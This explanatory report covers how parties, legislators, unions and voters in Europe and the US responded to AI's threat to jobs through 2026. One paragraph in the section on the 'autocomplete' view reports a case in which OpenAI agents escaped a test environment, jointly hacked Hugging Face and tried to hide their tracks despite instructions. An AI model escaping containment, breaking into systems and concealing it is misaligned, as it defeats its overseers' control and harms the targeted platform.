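| Social democrats | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and the radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement |

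Radical left parties were the most consistent in wanting to limit how employers and technology companies use AI. In 2025, for example, a speaker from Germany's Die Linke described AI as a risk to workers and called for public rules on its use. Radical left parties also mentioned compensation more often than most other parties, but much less often than regulation.

Greens usually saw AI as a threat too, but they were as likely to support enabling AI as regulating it. Some may want public investment in AI that serves social or environmental goals.

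In their speeches, social democrats who described AI as a threat usually asked for regulation, while those who described it as an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted enablement. Their middle position is an average of the two, so it could change quickly if one side became more influential. For now, the strongest parliamentary opposition to how AI is changing work comes from the radical left rather than the parties that unions built or helped build a century ago.

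Training proposals were about equally common in all the party families. Training is easy for any party to support because it can help firms adopt AI or help workers who have lost their jobs to it.

#### The radical right

Radical-right politicians mostly talked about AI in terms of competitiveness, national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries. They mentioned threats slightly more than the mainstream right did, but threats were not their main theme, even though the studies of robots found that workers exposed to automation in western Europe were more likely than others to vote for the radical right. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that competitiveness and national strength fit the radical right's usual nationalist language better than workplace regulation does.

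The radical right's enthusiasm for AI could leave some of its voters looking for another party if AI threatens their jobs. But the radical right gained support in places with many robots while campaigning mainly on other issues, such as immigration, so it could still keep displaced workers or even attract more of them.

Its position could also change. *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an opinion article on LabourList, a British site that covers the Labour Party, reports that parts of the Trump movement are already moving quickly towards a populist position on AI.

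### Government and opposition

Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and support enablement. Opposition parties focused more on threats and regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family, country and year, but it was smaller than the divide between the radical left and the right. Governments have to deliver growth and run public services, which gives them reasons to emphasise AI's benefits. The study doesn't isolate the effect of taking office on a party's position.

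If holding office has this effect, the radical left may be hostile to AI partly because it is usually in opposition. American Democrats also wrote most of their recent bills on AI and jobs while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, so they might become less critical of AI if they won the presidency.

#### Two European examples

Britain's Labour Party illustrates the social democrats' two positions. Its 2024 manifesto promised to remove planning barriers to new data centres. Its separate plan for employment rights said employers should have to consult and negotiate with staff before introducing surveillance technology. In a 2025 speech cited by Chueri and Törnberg, a Labour speaker acknowledged that AI would displace workers and emphasised free training. LabourList's article argues that Britain relies too heavily on American technology investment to resist AI, and that the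 government should instead redistribute the gains and protect workers from sudden job losses.

Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, which many scholars class as radical right, leads Italy's government. Italy's AI law of September 2025 authorised up to €1 billion of investment in companies working on AI, cybersecurity and related technologies. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI, and it created an observatory at the labour ministry to study AI's effects on employment. Based on the speeches, we would expect this emphasis on investment from a radical right party, but also from a party in government, so we can't tell from this case whether ideology or being in government matters more.

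### What speeches leave out

The study shows how parties talk about AI and work, which could differ from what they would do. Giving a speech is easier than passing a law, which may require money, a majority and the agreement of coalition partners. Politicians may also speak for the record on a subject their party has no plans to act on.

The study mostly covers debates in lower houses or single-chamber parliaments, including the US House of Representatives. American speeches leaned strongly towards presenting AI as an opportunity, but the figures leave out the Senate, where Bernie Sanders on the left and Josh Hawley on the right have been among AI's loudest critics. Including the Senate might not change the average much, but it would make the disagreement easier to see.

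The sample includes only countries with usable official records, so it isn't representative. Taiwan and Singapore discussed AI and work the most, but excluding them didn't change the overall pattern. A bigger limitation is that the data end in April 2026, before Congress received its most ambitious bills on AI job loss.

### Restricting AI in Congress

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate's health and labour committee published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each occupation the technology could replace. Their figure is more than ten times the Tufts forecast of 9.3 million and is much closer to a measure of exposure than a forecast of displacement.

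Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres on 25 March 2026, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The moratorium would also stop upgrades. It would end only when Congress passed a wider AI law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Ocasio-Cortez's June announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), names nine Democratic cosponsors and says the wider law would have to ensure that workers share in AI's economic gains, but leaves Congress to decide how.

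This is an indirect way to protect jobs. Fewer data centres would limit the computing power available for AI and probably make it more expensive, but firms could still use existing models and data centres to replace staff. The bill also responds to complaints that have little to do with work, such as higher electricity prices. In March, the Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report PBS published as *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*.

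Sanders also wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. It would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that the bill has been stalled in the Senate Commerce Committee since September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. All the unpassed federal bills will expire with the current Congress, so their sponsors would also have to reintroduce them. Donald Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

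#### Republican proposals

The Trump administration's main policy is to support AI's growth. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, and retraining for workers. Right-wing parties in other countries said much the same.

Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, is more critical. With Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, he introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. The bill would require companies and federal agencies to report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. One of them, Sara Jacobs, says the data would also cover changes in hiring. Hiring data would make the bill considerably more useful than a count of layoffs, because much of the displacement so far seems to involve people firms never hired.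 Neither version has become law.

In February 2026 Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that data centres supply their own power so that they don't raise other customers' bills. After the midterms Hawley urged Senate Republicans to back a national moratorium on data centres before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Roger Marshall of Kansas has said he would support local moratoriums. Jon Husted of Ohio proposed making technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centres need, but Democrats blocked his bill.

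Sanders and Hawley support a similar policy from opposite sides of the Senate, but their agreement is limited. Hawley has mostly justified his data-centre proposals by the cost of electricity, and a voter who wants cheaper power may have no interest in limiting what AI can do at work.

### What the states have passed

States have gone further than Congress, mostly by regulating how employers use AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, reviewed three years of state bills and found that Democratic bills on labour mostly dealt with monitoring staff and with automated decisions about hiring and firing. Republican bills focused more on collecting data, reporting AI's effects on jobs and planning for the workforce.

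California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the largest set of workplace laws on 30 September 2026. One bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision with other information. Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored this law and another on layoffs. Other laws restrict software that infers workers' emotions and ban surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

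Two laws that Newsom signed earlier in September directly prevent displacement, though only in public education. One bars California State University from replacing its faculty with AI, and the other requires public school employees to be human. In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Merchant (2026) welcomes the new protections but concedes that they are among the few in the country.

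The law on layoffs takes effect in July 2027. It requires employers to say, in notices they already have to give, if AI wholly or substantially caused a mass layoff by replacing or automating jobs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed both this law and the one on dismissals, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

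New York's experience suggests that such notices may reveal very little. The state began asking employers in 2025 whether a layoff was related to AI, and about a year later none had said yes, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all the cuts it recorded. Some employers may blame AI in public because it sounds better to investors than weak sales. Others may avoid mentioning it on an official form, particularly if the rules don't explain what counts. Connecticut also requires employers to disclose whether layoffs are connected to AI, under a law that took effect in October.

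### Does any bill prepare for mass displacement?

In May, *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argued that no state or federal bill had yet responded with populist measures to the vast displacement that AI executives were predicting. This was broadly fair at the time. The data-centre moratorium was drastic, but it left support for workers to a future law. The claim has been out of date at the federal level since August.

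| Federal bill introduced in 2026 | Main sponsor | What it offers workers | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | Greg Casar, Democrat | Publicly funded jobs | August |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act | Mark Kelly, Democrat | Training, paid work and a stronger safety net | September |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Ron Wyden, Democrat | Longer and broader unemployment insurance | October |

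Casar's bill is the clearest counterexample, because he wrote it specifically for mass unemployment. According to his announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), large AI companies would pay a tax based on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever was higher. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and companies often charge by the token. A firm that used a freely downloadable model to cut its labour costs would pay the tax itself.

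The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs by funding housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme could grow when more people needed it.

Suppose, for illustration, that companies sold $300 billion of taxable AI services a year and paid 10% of it in tax, and that each publicly funded job cost $75,000 a year, including overheads. The tax would raise $30 billion, enough to fund 400,000 jobs. That would replace only about 4% of the 9.3 million jobs in the Tufts forecast, and funding all of them would take almost $700 billion a year. Casar also hopes the tax will discourage firms from automating jobs, but the more it does so, the less money it will raise.

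Kelly, a senator from Arizona, would also tax the companies that gain most from AI. His announcement, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), describes a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. His list of endorsements, *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), includes the presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers, as well as the head of RAISE US, whose partners include AI companies. This is unusually broad support for a new tax. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many of the recent bills in Congress centre on training, which parties of all kinds tend to support.

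Wyden's bill is the most conventional form of compensation. It would let unemployment benefits last up to 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, when unemployment reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That threshold is high enough that a rise in unemployment from 4.5% to 6.5%, or about three million more people out of work, would not trigger the full 52 weeks. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* speculates that a two-point rise would be enough to cause a populist backlash if people blamed AI for it.

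Unemployment insurance also generally depends on having had a job, so a graduate whom no firm has hired usually can't claim it. For young people, the bill's broader eligibility rules could therefore matter more than its extra weeks of benefits. Sanders proposed paying people $1,000 a year, regardless of employment, from a government stake in AI companies. That would replace only 2% of a $50,000 salary.

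All three bills in the table come from Democrats, and Wyden's cosponsors include the party's Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. Support for compensation has spread beyond Sanders and his allies to the party's leadership, even though compensation hardly featured in the parliamentary speeches. Republicans who want to help displaced workers have so far put more effort into counting them than into compensating them. If that difference lasted, it would give worried workers a reason to prefer one party over the other, which they didn't have during the automation scare of the 1960s.

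## Why were some political movements slow to take up AI?

Many left-wing writers and academics were slow to take AI seriously because they didn't believe it could do much of people's work. Left-wing politicians and unions were usually quicker. Few people on the right doubted the technology, but Republican leaders had powerful supporters who wanted to develop it as fast as possible. Centrist governments wanted investment in AI. Unions disagreed with one another because AI created work for some of their members and threatened the jobs of others.

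### The charge against the left

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer that the left had largely refused to engage with a technology that could affect billions of livelihoods. His article, *The left is missing out on AI*, was the most widely discussed version of this criticism. He drew mainly on The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and n+1, American magazines that had all published claims that language models merely predict words, match patterns or rearrange old text. In autumn 2025, n+1 also predicted that AI's rapid improvement would stall, but within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released much more capable models.

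Four quotations show that these magazines published the view, but not how many people on the left held it. Kagan-Kans also cites social media, including a post with more than 70,000 likes, but he didn't count left-wing articles that took AI seriously. He largely exempts politicians, who hear from worried voters. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman then running for Congress, told Kagan-Kans that constituents came to him afraid of AI's abilities rather than doubtful of them.

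In *It's time to come to grips with AI* (January 2025), the election forecaster Nate Silver complained that the left was ignoring AI and that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had hardly mentioned it on social media. His criticism was soon out of date, because Sanders's staff published their forecast of job losses that October, and he and Ocasio-Cortez proposed their data-centre moratorium five months later.

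### Where the autocomplete view came from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. In a 2021 paper, the linguist Emily Bender and three co-authors called these models "stochastic parrots", meaning they string words together by probability without knowing what the words refer to. Other researchers have cited the paper about 8,000 times, and Kagan-Kans thinks many left-wing writers picked up its argument second-hand.

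Bender argues on philosophical grounds that a system trained only on the form of language can't, even in principle, learn meaning. Someone who had read thousands of menus in a language she didn't speak might write a convincing new one without knowing which dishes contained meat. If Bender is right, no improvement in a model's performance would prove that it understands anything. But then we can't use her argument to work out which jobs a model could do, because employers pay for the work and not for the understanding behind it.

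Writers on the left also had good reasons to distrust the people selling AI. Matt Bruenig, a left-wing policy writer who doesn't dismiss AI as autocomplete, told Kagan-Kans that the technology industry had spent the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which seemed useless for producing anything. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, said people were baffled by executives who warned that AI might destroy the world and then built it. Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that the venture capital business model requires hype. These are reasons to discount a company's forecasts about its own product, but they aren't evidence about what the product can do.

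Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks that researchers who expected rapid progress tended to leave universities for companies, which had the computing power they needed. Those who stayed were more sceptical on average. Academic publishing is also slow, so a journal article about AI often describes models that companies have already replaced. People who trusted professors more than companies would therefore have heard mostly from sceptics. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on the impressions of people Kagan-Kans interviewed. He adds that the same split probably made company researchers too optimistic.

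### Does the view fit what models do now?

By late 2026, thinking of AI as autocomplete was a poor way to judge what it could do at work. Predicting the next word is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers, and train the model to work through problems in steps.

Gita Jackson disagrees in Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, a reply to Kagan-Kans. She argues that doing simple maths billions of times doesn't make it any less simple. Each step is simple, but all software consists of simple steps, including software that can land an aircraft. Jackson also points out that models often miscount the Rs in "strawberry". This happens because they process text in chunks, not letters, and a model that first spells the word out can usually count them. The mistake is weak evidence of whether the same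 model can draft a contract.

Text generators can also do more demanding things. By September 2026, OpenAI had lost control of a swarm of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. According to *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), the agents escaped from a test environment, worked together to hack the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to cover their tracks, although people had told them not to go online. They did all this by generating text.

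Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), a review of Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, describes the reviewer's friend, a software engineer who gives hard problems to Claude. It solves in minutes what his team might once have discussed for over an hour. He doesn't mind getting the solution, but he dreads hearing colleagues suggest Claude because they no longer see him as an authority. One engineer's story proves little, but it is consistent with the fall in junior employment in the payroll records. Even Brian Merchant, one of the industry's best-known critics, told a Carnegie Endowment interviewer that AI is useful and can write decent code.

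Some socialists have kept the older view. In *Socialists and AI*, Chenglin Lee (2026) still held in November that AI doesn't generate new ideas and only returns what people have fed it. The British socialist Richard Seymour dismissed AI risk as "100 percent bullshit" in September, but he was responding to fears of human extinction. Sceptics who agree with him may still expect AI to take jobs.

#### How disbelief affects politics

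A movement that thinks AI is mostly a bubble sees no need to prepare for it, because it expects the bubble to burst. The LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, published an argument that the real danger to American jobs is the collapse of that bubble, not automation. A crash could put many people out of work, but the existing models would remain.

Many sceptics also use the word "criti-hype", coined by the scholar Lee Vinsel in 2021 for criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies selling it. On this view, a politician who warns of mass unemployment gives AI companies free advertising. But a warning that benefits AI companies can still be correct. Phillips also replies that many people who warn about AI have nothing to sell, such as the governor of the Bank of England, who is worried about banks' computer systems.

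### Employers can cut jobs too early

Kagan-Kans sees a contradiction in the writer Cory Doctorow's argument that bosses are replacing workers with AI that can't do their jobs. But employers can do this, and can even profit from it.

Suppose a firm spends $5 million a year on 100 customer-support staff. It replaces them with a chatbot that costs $1 million, and the chatbot's bad answers drive away customers who brought in $2 million of profit. The firm is still $2 million better off, although the service is worse and 100 people are out of work. If the lost customers had brought in $4.5 million of profit, the firm would have lost money and might have hired people again.

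The LPE Project reports that some companies claimed to have replaced workers with AI, then quietly rehired them or gave the work to gig workers. Others have used the threat of replacement to get more work for less pay. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, the left-wing critic Hagen Blix argues that hardly any of the problems AI causes would disappear with the hype, because companies would still have the same aims.

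Doctorow's argument is therefore a sound warning about employers, and unions can act on it without settling what AI will eventually be able to do. It is weaker as a forecast, because firms have a reason to rehire only if the software that replaced their workers is bad. A movement that prepares only for bad software will ask for rules on dismissal, and it may have nothing to offer people whose work never comes back.

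### Was the left winning?

Merchant answered Kagan-Kans within days in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He pointed to polls in which more Americans were concerned than enthusiastic about AI, to local campaigns that had stopped data centres, and to state laws with majority support. He also cited the 2023 strikes by Hollywood actors and writers, who demanded limits on AI and won wide public sympathy.

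Events since then have partly supported him. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by Brookings. California's governor signed a version of one of the bills Merchant mentions, the No Robo Bosses Act, that September.

It is harder to credit the left with changing public opinion on AI. In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats were. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points between early 2026 and the summer, to 61%, while broader views of AI stayed stable. Many people apparently turned against having a data centre nearby without changing their minds about AI.

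Merchant and Kagan-Kans are also judging different things. Merchant asks whether the left is restraining AI companies, and Kagan-Kans asks whether it understands what is coming. A campaign can stop a data centre without having a plan for accountants who lose their jobs to a model running elsewhere.

Catherine Bracy's organisation, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 labour, civil rights and consumer groups working on AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she finds Merchant persuasive about policy but mostly sides with the critics on politics. She thinks it doesn't matter politically whether AI is close to human ability, because it is already changing society. She also attributes much of the left's success to the industry's bad behaviour.

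Bracy thinks the left talks too much about corporate power and algorithmic bias. She contrasts this with conservatives such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and with religious leaders, who talk about children, relationships and the dignity of work. She may overestimate how much a better message would achieve. In most experiments that gave people information about automation, their policy preferences hardly changed. But those experiments mainly described job losses, and some workers turned down a full salary for not working, which suggests she is right about the dignity of work.

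#### Socialists who took job loss seriously

American socialists were arguing about AI in 2026, and some left-wing writers had been preparing for displacement well before Kagan-Kans complained. Jacobin's *AI-Driven Worker Displacement Is a Serious Threat*, from July 2025, called for immediate egalitarian policies. In August 2026 the magazine published Nuno Teles's case that AI threatens wages more than jobs. In October it ran *The Bosses' Oldest Dream* (2026), an extract from *Obsolete* in which Lovely treats replacing workers as the industry's central aim and cites the payroll evidence that it has begun. Lovely calls himself a reformer and argues that present harms and possible catastrophes both come from competition and concentrated power. His colleague Branko Marcetic instead stressed the harm AI already does in war and health care, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's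 Already Here* (2026).

In Europe, some parties gave AI less attention than their own ideas would suggest. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *Why left-wing parties are not pushing for GenAI*, recalls that Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams urged the left to demand full automation and a basic income a decade ago. Germany's Social Democrats promised in 2024 that digital productivity gains would shorten working hours, but left this out of their 2025 platform. Die Linke wanted to share the benefits of AI fairly, but put this at the end of a 60-page manifesto. Tobias Woelki, one of its elected officials, said that surveillance and algorithmic management were more tangible to voters.

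Kayser-Bril himself doubts that AI can replace people on any meaningful scale, citing the fall in European productivity since 2020. This is weak evidence because the pandemic and high energy prices reduced productivity in the same years, and AI could replace most of a country's translators without visibly changing the national average.

Another reason for delay is that the left hasn't decided what it wants. The conservative columnist Ross Douthat, in *The left need sharper AI politics*, says it could protect human jobs even where machines are cheaper, or accept the machines and tax the wealth they create. Greg Casar's token tax tries to do both. Douthat doesn't expect a fully developed left-wing programme until AI has changed the economy more. The writer Freddie deBoer went further and told him that a big enough change wouldn't need anyone to shout about it in advance. But new laws and unions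 take years to build, so waiting is risky if displacement comes quickly.

### Donors, China and the right

Kagan-Kans thought the right was more alert to AI than the left, because conservatives, whether they loved or feared it, at least agreed that it was real. Republican leaders took up AI early as a source of growth and power, but were much slower to take it up as a threat to workers.

Money is one explanation. The investor Marc Andreessen, a former Democrat, became a Republican donor, and another investor, David Sacks, helped set Trump's AI policy. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Bannon calls the faction that wants faster AI the strongest on paper because of its ties to the White House. Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes how Trump ordered his administration in December 2025 to sue states that regulate AI and withhold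 funds from them. In *Republicans Are Paralyzed on AI, Met With Boos, and Slipping in Polls* (2026), the columnist Jennifer Rubin concludes that technology donors have captured the Republican Party.

Competition with China would have led to much the same policy even without donors. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the argument that the two countries are racing to build the most advanced AI, so any constraint could give China the lead. Many Republicans sincerely believe this, and it is hard to tell how much their donors' money adds to their support for the policy.

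The China argument applies to fewer policies than its supporters assume, though. A ban on new data centres might slow American AI, but longer unemployment benefits wouldn't, since they affect workers only after a firm has adopted the technology. The race with China therefore can't explain why Republicans proposed so little compensation. Their usual opposition to higher taxes and welfare spending explains that better.

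Republicans who depend on working-class voters had begun to object. Josh Hawley spoke about AI's threat to working people at a national conservative conference in 2025. The Daily Herald reports that he and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas were among a growing group who thought AI's rapid expansion could damage the party's populist appeal. By June 2026 Amy Kremer, a former Tea Party leader, was one of AI's most prominent conservative critics, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026).

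Trump made it hard for his party to take up worries about AI. Greg Sargent (2026), in *Trump's Angry New Tirades on AI Wreck GOP Midterm Strategy*, recounts that in September Trump kept attacking AI's critics while other Republicans were trying to sound concerned. Vice President JD Vance sounded half-sceptical about AI that month. Alex Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, thinks this is a model for Republicans after Trump. Sounding half-sceptical would let them court worried voters without committing to any policy.

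### Why centrists hesitated

Centrist politicians had a simpler reason to hold back, since AI investment brought visible benefits to their states, while the job losses were uncertain and might happen elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, appeared with Amazon executives to announce $20 billion of spending on two data-centre projects. Refusing them would have lost the state the construction work without making its office workers any safer, because a model running in Virginia can replace someone in Pittsburgh. Other governors have the same reason to accept data centres.

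Centrists also had a political programme that suited the industry. The AI Now Institute, a left-leaning research group, argues that the "abundance agenda", which aims to make it easier to build things, gives AI companies a convenient argument for more energy. *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) found in September that national Democratic leaders were still reluctant to take on big technology companies, even though some of their strategists thought the issue was perfect for them.

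Governors changed course quickly once voters objected. New York's Kathy Hochul imposed the first statewide moratorium on large new data centres in July 2026. Within weeks Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new connections to the grid, and in August Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro signed an order he promoted as the country's strictest rules. All three were responding mainly to anger about the data centres themselves. National Democrats did not back longer unemployment benefits until the autumn.

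### Unions on both sides

Unions never had the luxury of treating AI as an abstract question, but their members have opposing interests. Ginny Hogan, in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), reports that union members do about a third of data-centre construction, three times their share of construction generally. Other building work was shrinking. Without data centres, private spending on non-residential construction would have been nearly 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, according to Chris Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*

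The positions below come from Mills Rodrigo, Nathan Bomey's *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (2026), and reports by WLRN (2026) and The Real News.

| Union | What members have at stake | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical workers (IBEW) | Years of work on data centres | Asked 900,000 members to oppose any moratorium |
| Office employees (OPEIU) | Office jobs that AI could do | President wants unions to oppose data centres together |
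| Teamsters | Driving jobs | Wants a human "safety operator" in driverless trucks and taxis |
| American Federation of Teachers | Classroom work that AI is changing | Trains teachers with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic; doesn't support a national moratorium |
| AFL-CIO, the main federation | All of the above except the Teamsters, who are outside it | Wants legal limits on AI at work but no moratorium |

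The electricians' gain is immediate and easy to see. About 700 union members are already building one OpenAI and Oracle campus in Michigan, and they know who is paying them. Nobody can yet identify the office workers who might be replaced by the models running there. Unions also answer to their current members, which doesn't include graduates who are still looking for their first job.

Data centres make unions look more divided about job loss than they are. An electrician can want to build a data centre and also want a law that stops employers from using AI to dismiss people. The AFL-CIO holds roughly that position, and AI dominated its convention in June, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026). In the federation's own poll, *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*, workers trusted unions more than either party to protect them from AI. The federation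 has an interest in that result, but many Americans trust neither party on AI, so another group could win their trust.

After the midterms, the veteran organiser Stephen Lerner urged unions to stop hesitating and join the campaign against data centres. Portside republished his article as *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026). In December, Mills Rodrigo still found local residents, not unions, leading the opposition. Hogan suggests that construction unions instead use their position to demand job protection and a share of the profits. These unions have the kind of power that miners and railwaymen had when they built Britain's Labour Party, because AI companies can't expand without them. So far the building trades have used that power mainly to win construction work and training, and some have joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a campaign against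 moratoriums.

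## Did AI move votes in the 2026 US midterms?

Anger about data centres probably won Democrats some votes in November 2026, but there is very little evidence that fear of losing work to AI did. Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress. They won Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa and at least five governorships that Republicans had held. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, also lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as reasons to expect a Democratic win, so the overall result is almost no evidence of AI's effect on votes.

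### Signs that data centres mattered

AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, according to an exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the poll, 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans opposed having one built in their community. Most people who opposed one voted for Democrats.

Local votes were even more lopsided. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that by Ballotpedia's count, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans, and defeated 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted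 46 wins for the restrictive side in 47 measures, with 73% of about 260,000 votes.

The council in Wilmington, Ohio, had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

These results show how strongly people felt in places that were already fighting over data centres. A town usually votes on one only if a developer has proposed it or worried residents have organised, so the 41 contests weren't a representative sample of the country. Recent midterms have also drawn more than 100 million voters, several hundred times the number of votes in these contests.

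Candidates who campaigned against data centres won some important races. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called Ohio's Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

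In a post-election poll by Hart Research, voters in battleground districts preferred Democrats to Republicans on data centres by 21 points. Neither party had led in August, according to Climate Power, the advocacy group that published the result (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). The group campaigns for clean energy and wants Democrats to pursue the issue, so it has a reason to publicise this finding. Some of the lead could also come from people who had decided to vote Democratic for other reasons and then preferred the party on most issues.

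### Signs that they didn't

In NBC's October poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their votes, and AI came last with 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at a webinar described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). He added that the same respondents, when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

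The libertarian magazine Reason cites an analysis posted on X which found that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason suggests that candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so Democrats couldn't use the issue to set themselves apart. The gap may also have a simpler explanation, because parties buy most of their advertising in close races, and a Democrat in a close race will usually do worse than one in a safe seat whatever the ads are about. A fair test would compare Democrats in equally competitive districts.

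Campaigns acted as if the issue mattered. According to Climate Power's memo, $311 million was spent on ads that mentioned AI data centres in 137 races, including $234 million by Democrats. But shortly before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centres were performing poorly.

### How can 56% and 1% both be right?

The polls asked different questions, and some asked about AI while others asked about data centres.

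| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| TrueDot, asked yes or no first | Candidates' positions on data centres influenced vote | 33% |
| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in vote | 3% |
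| NBC, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal, after the election | AI drove vote | 1% |

NBC's exit poll let voters rate as many issues as they liked as crucial or major factors. 90% of voters gave government corruption that rating, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centres, that adds up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of these five issues as crucial or major. When people can name only one issue, the shares add up to 100%, and an issue that most people rank fifth will get almost nothing.

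In late October, TrueDot polled 1,952 registered voters and tested how a question's wording affected their answers. It asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% ended up saying they had. Someone asked "how much?" may feel that "not at all" is the wrong answer. OpenAI paid for the poll and would probably prefer voters not to care about data centres, but a 24-point gap between random halves is far too large to be chance.

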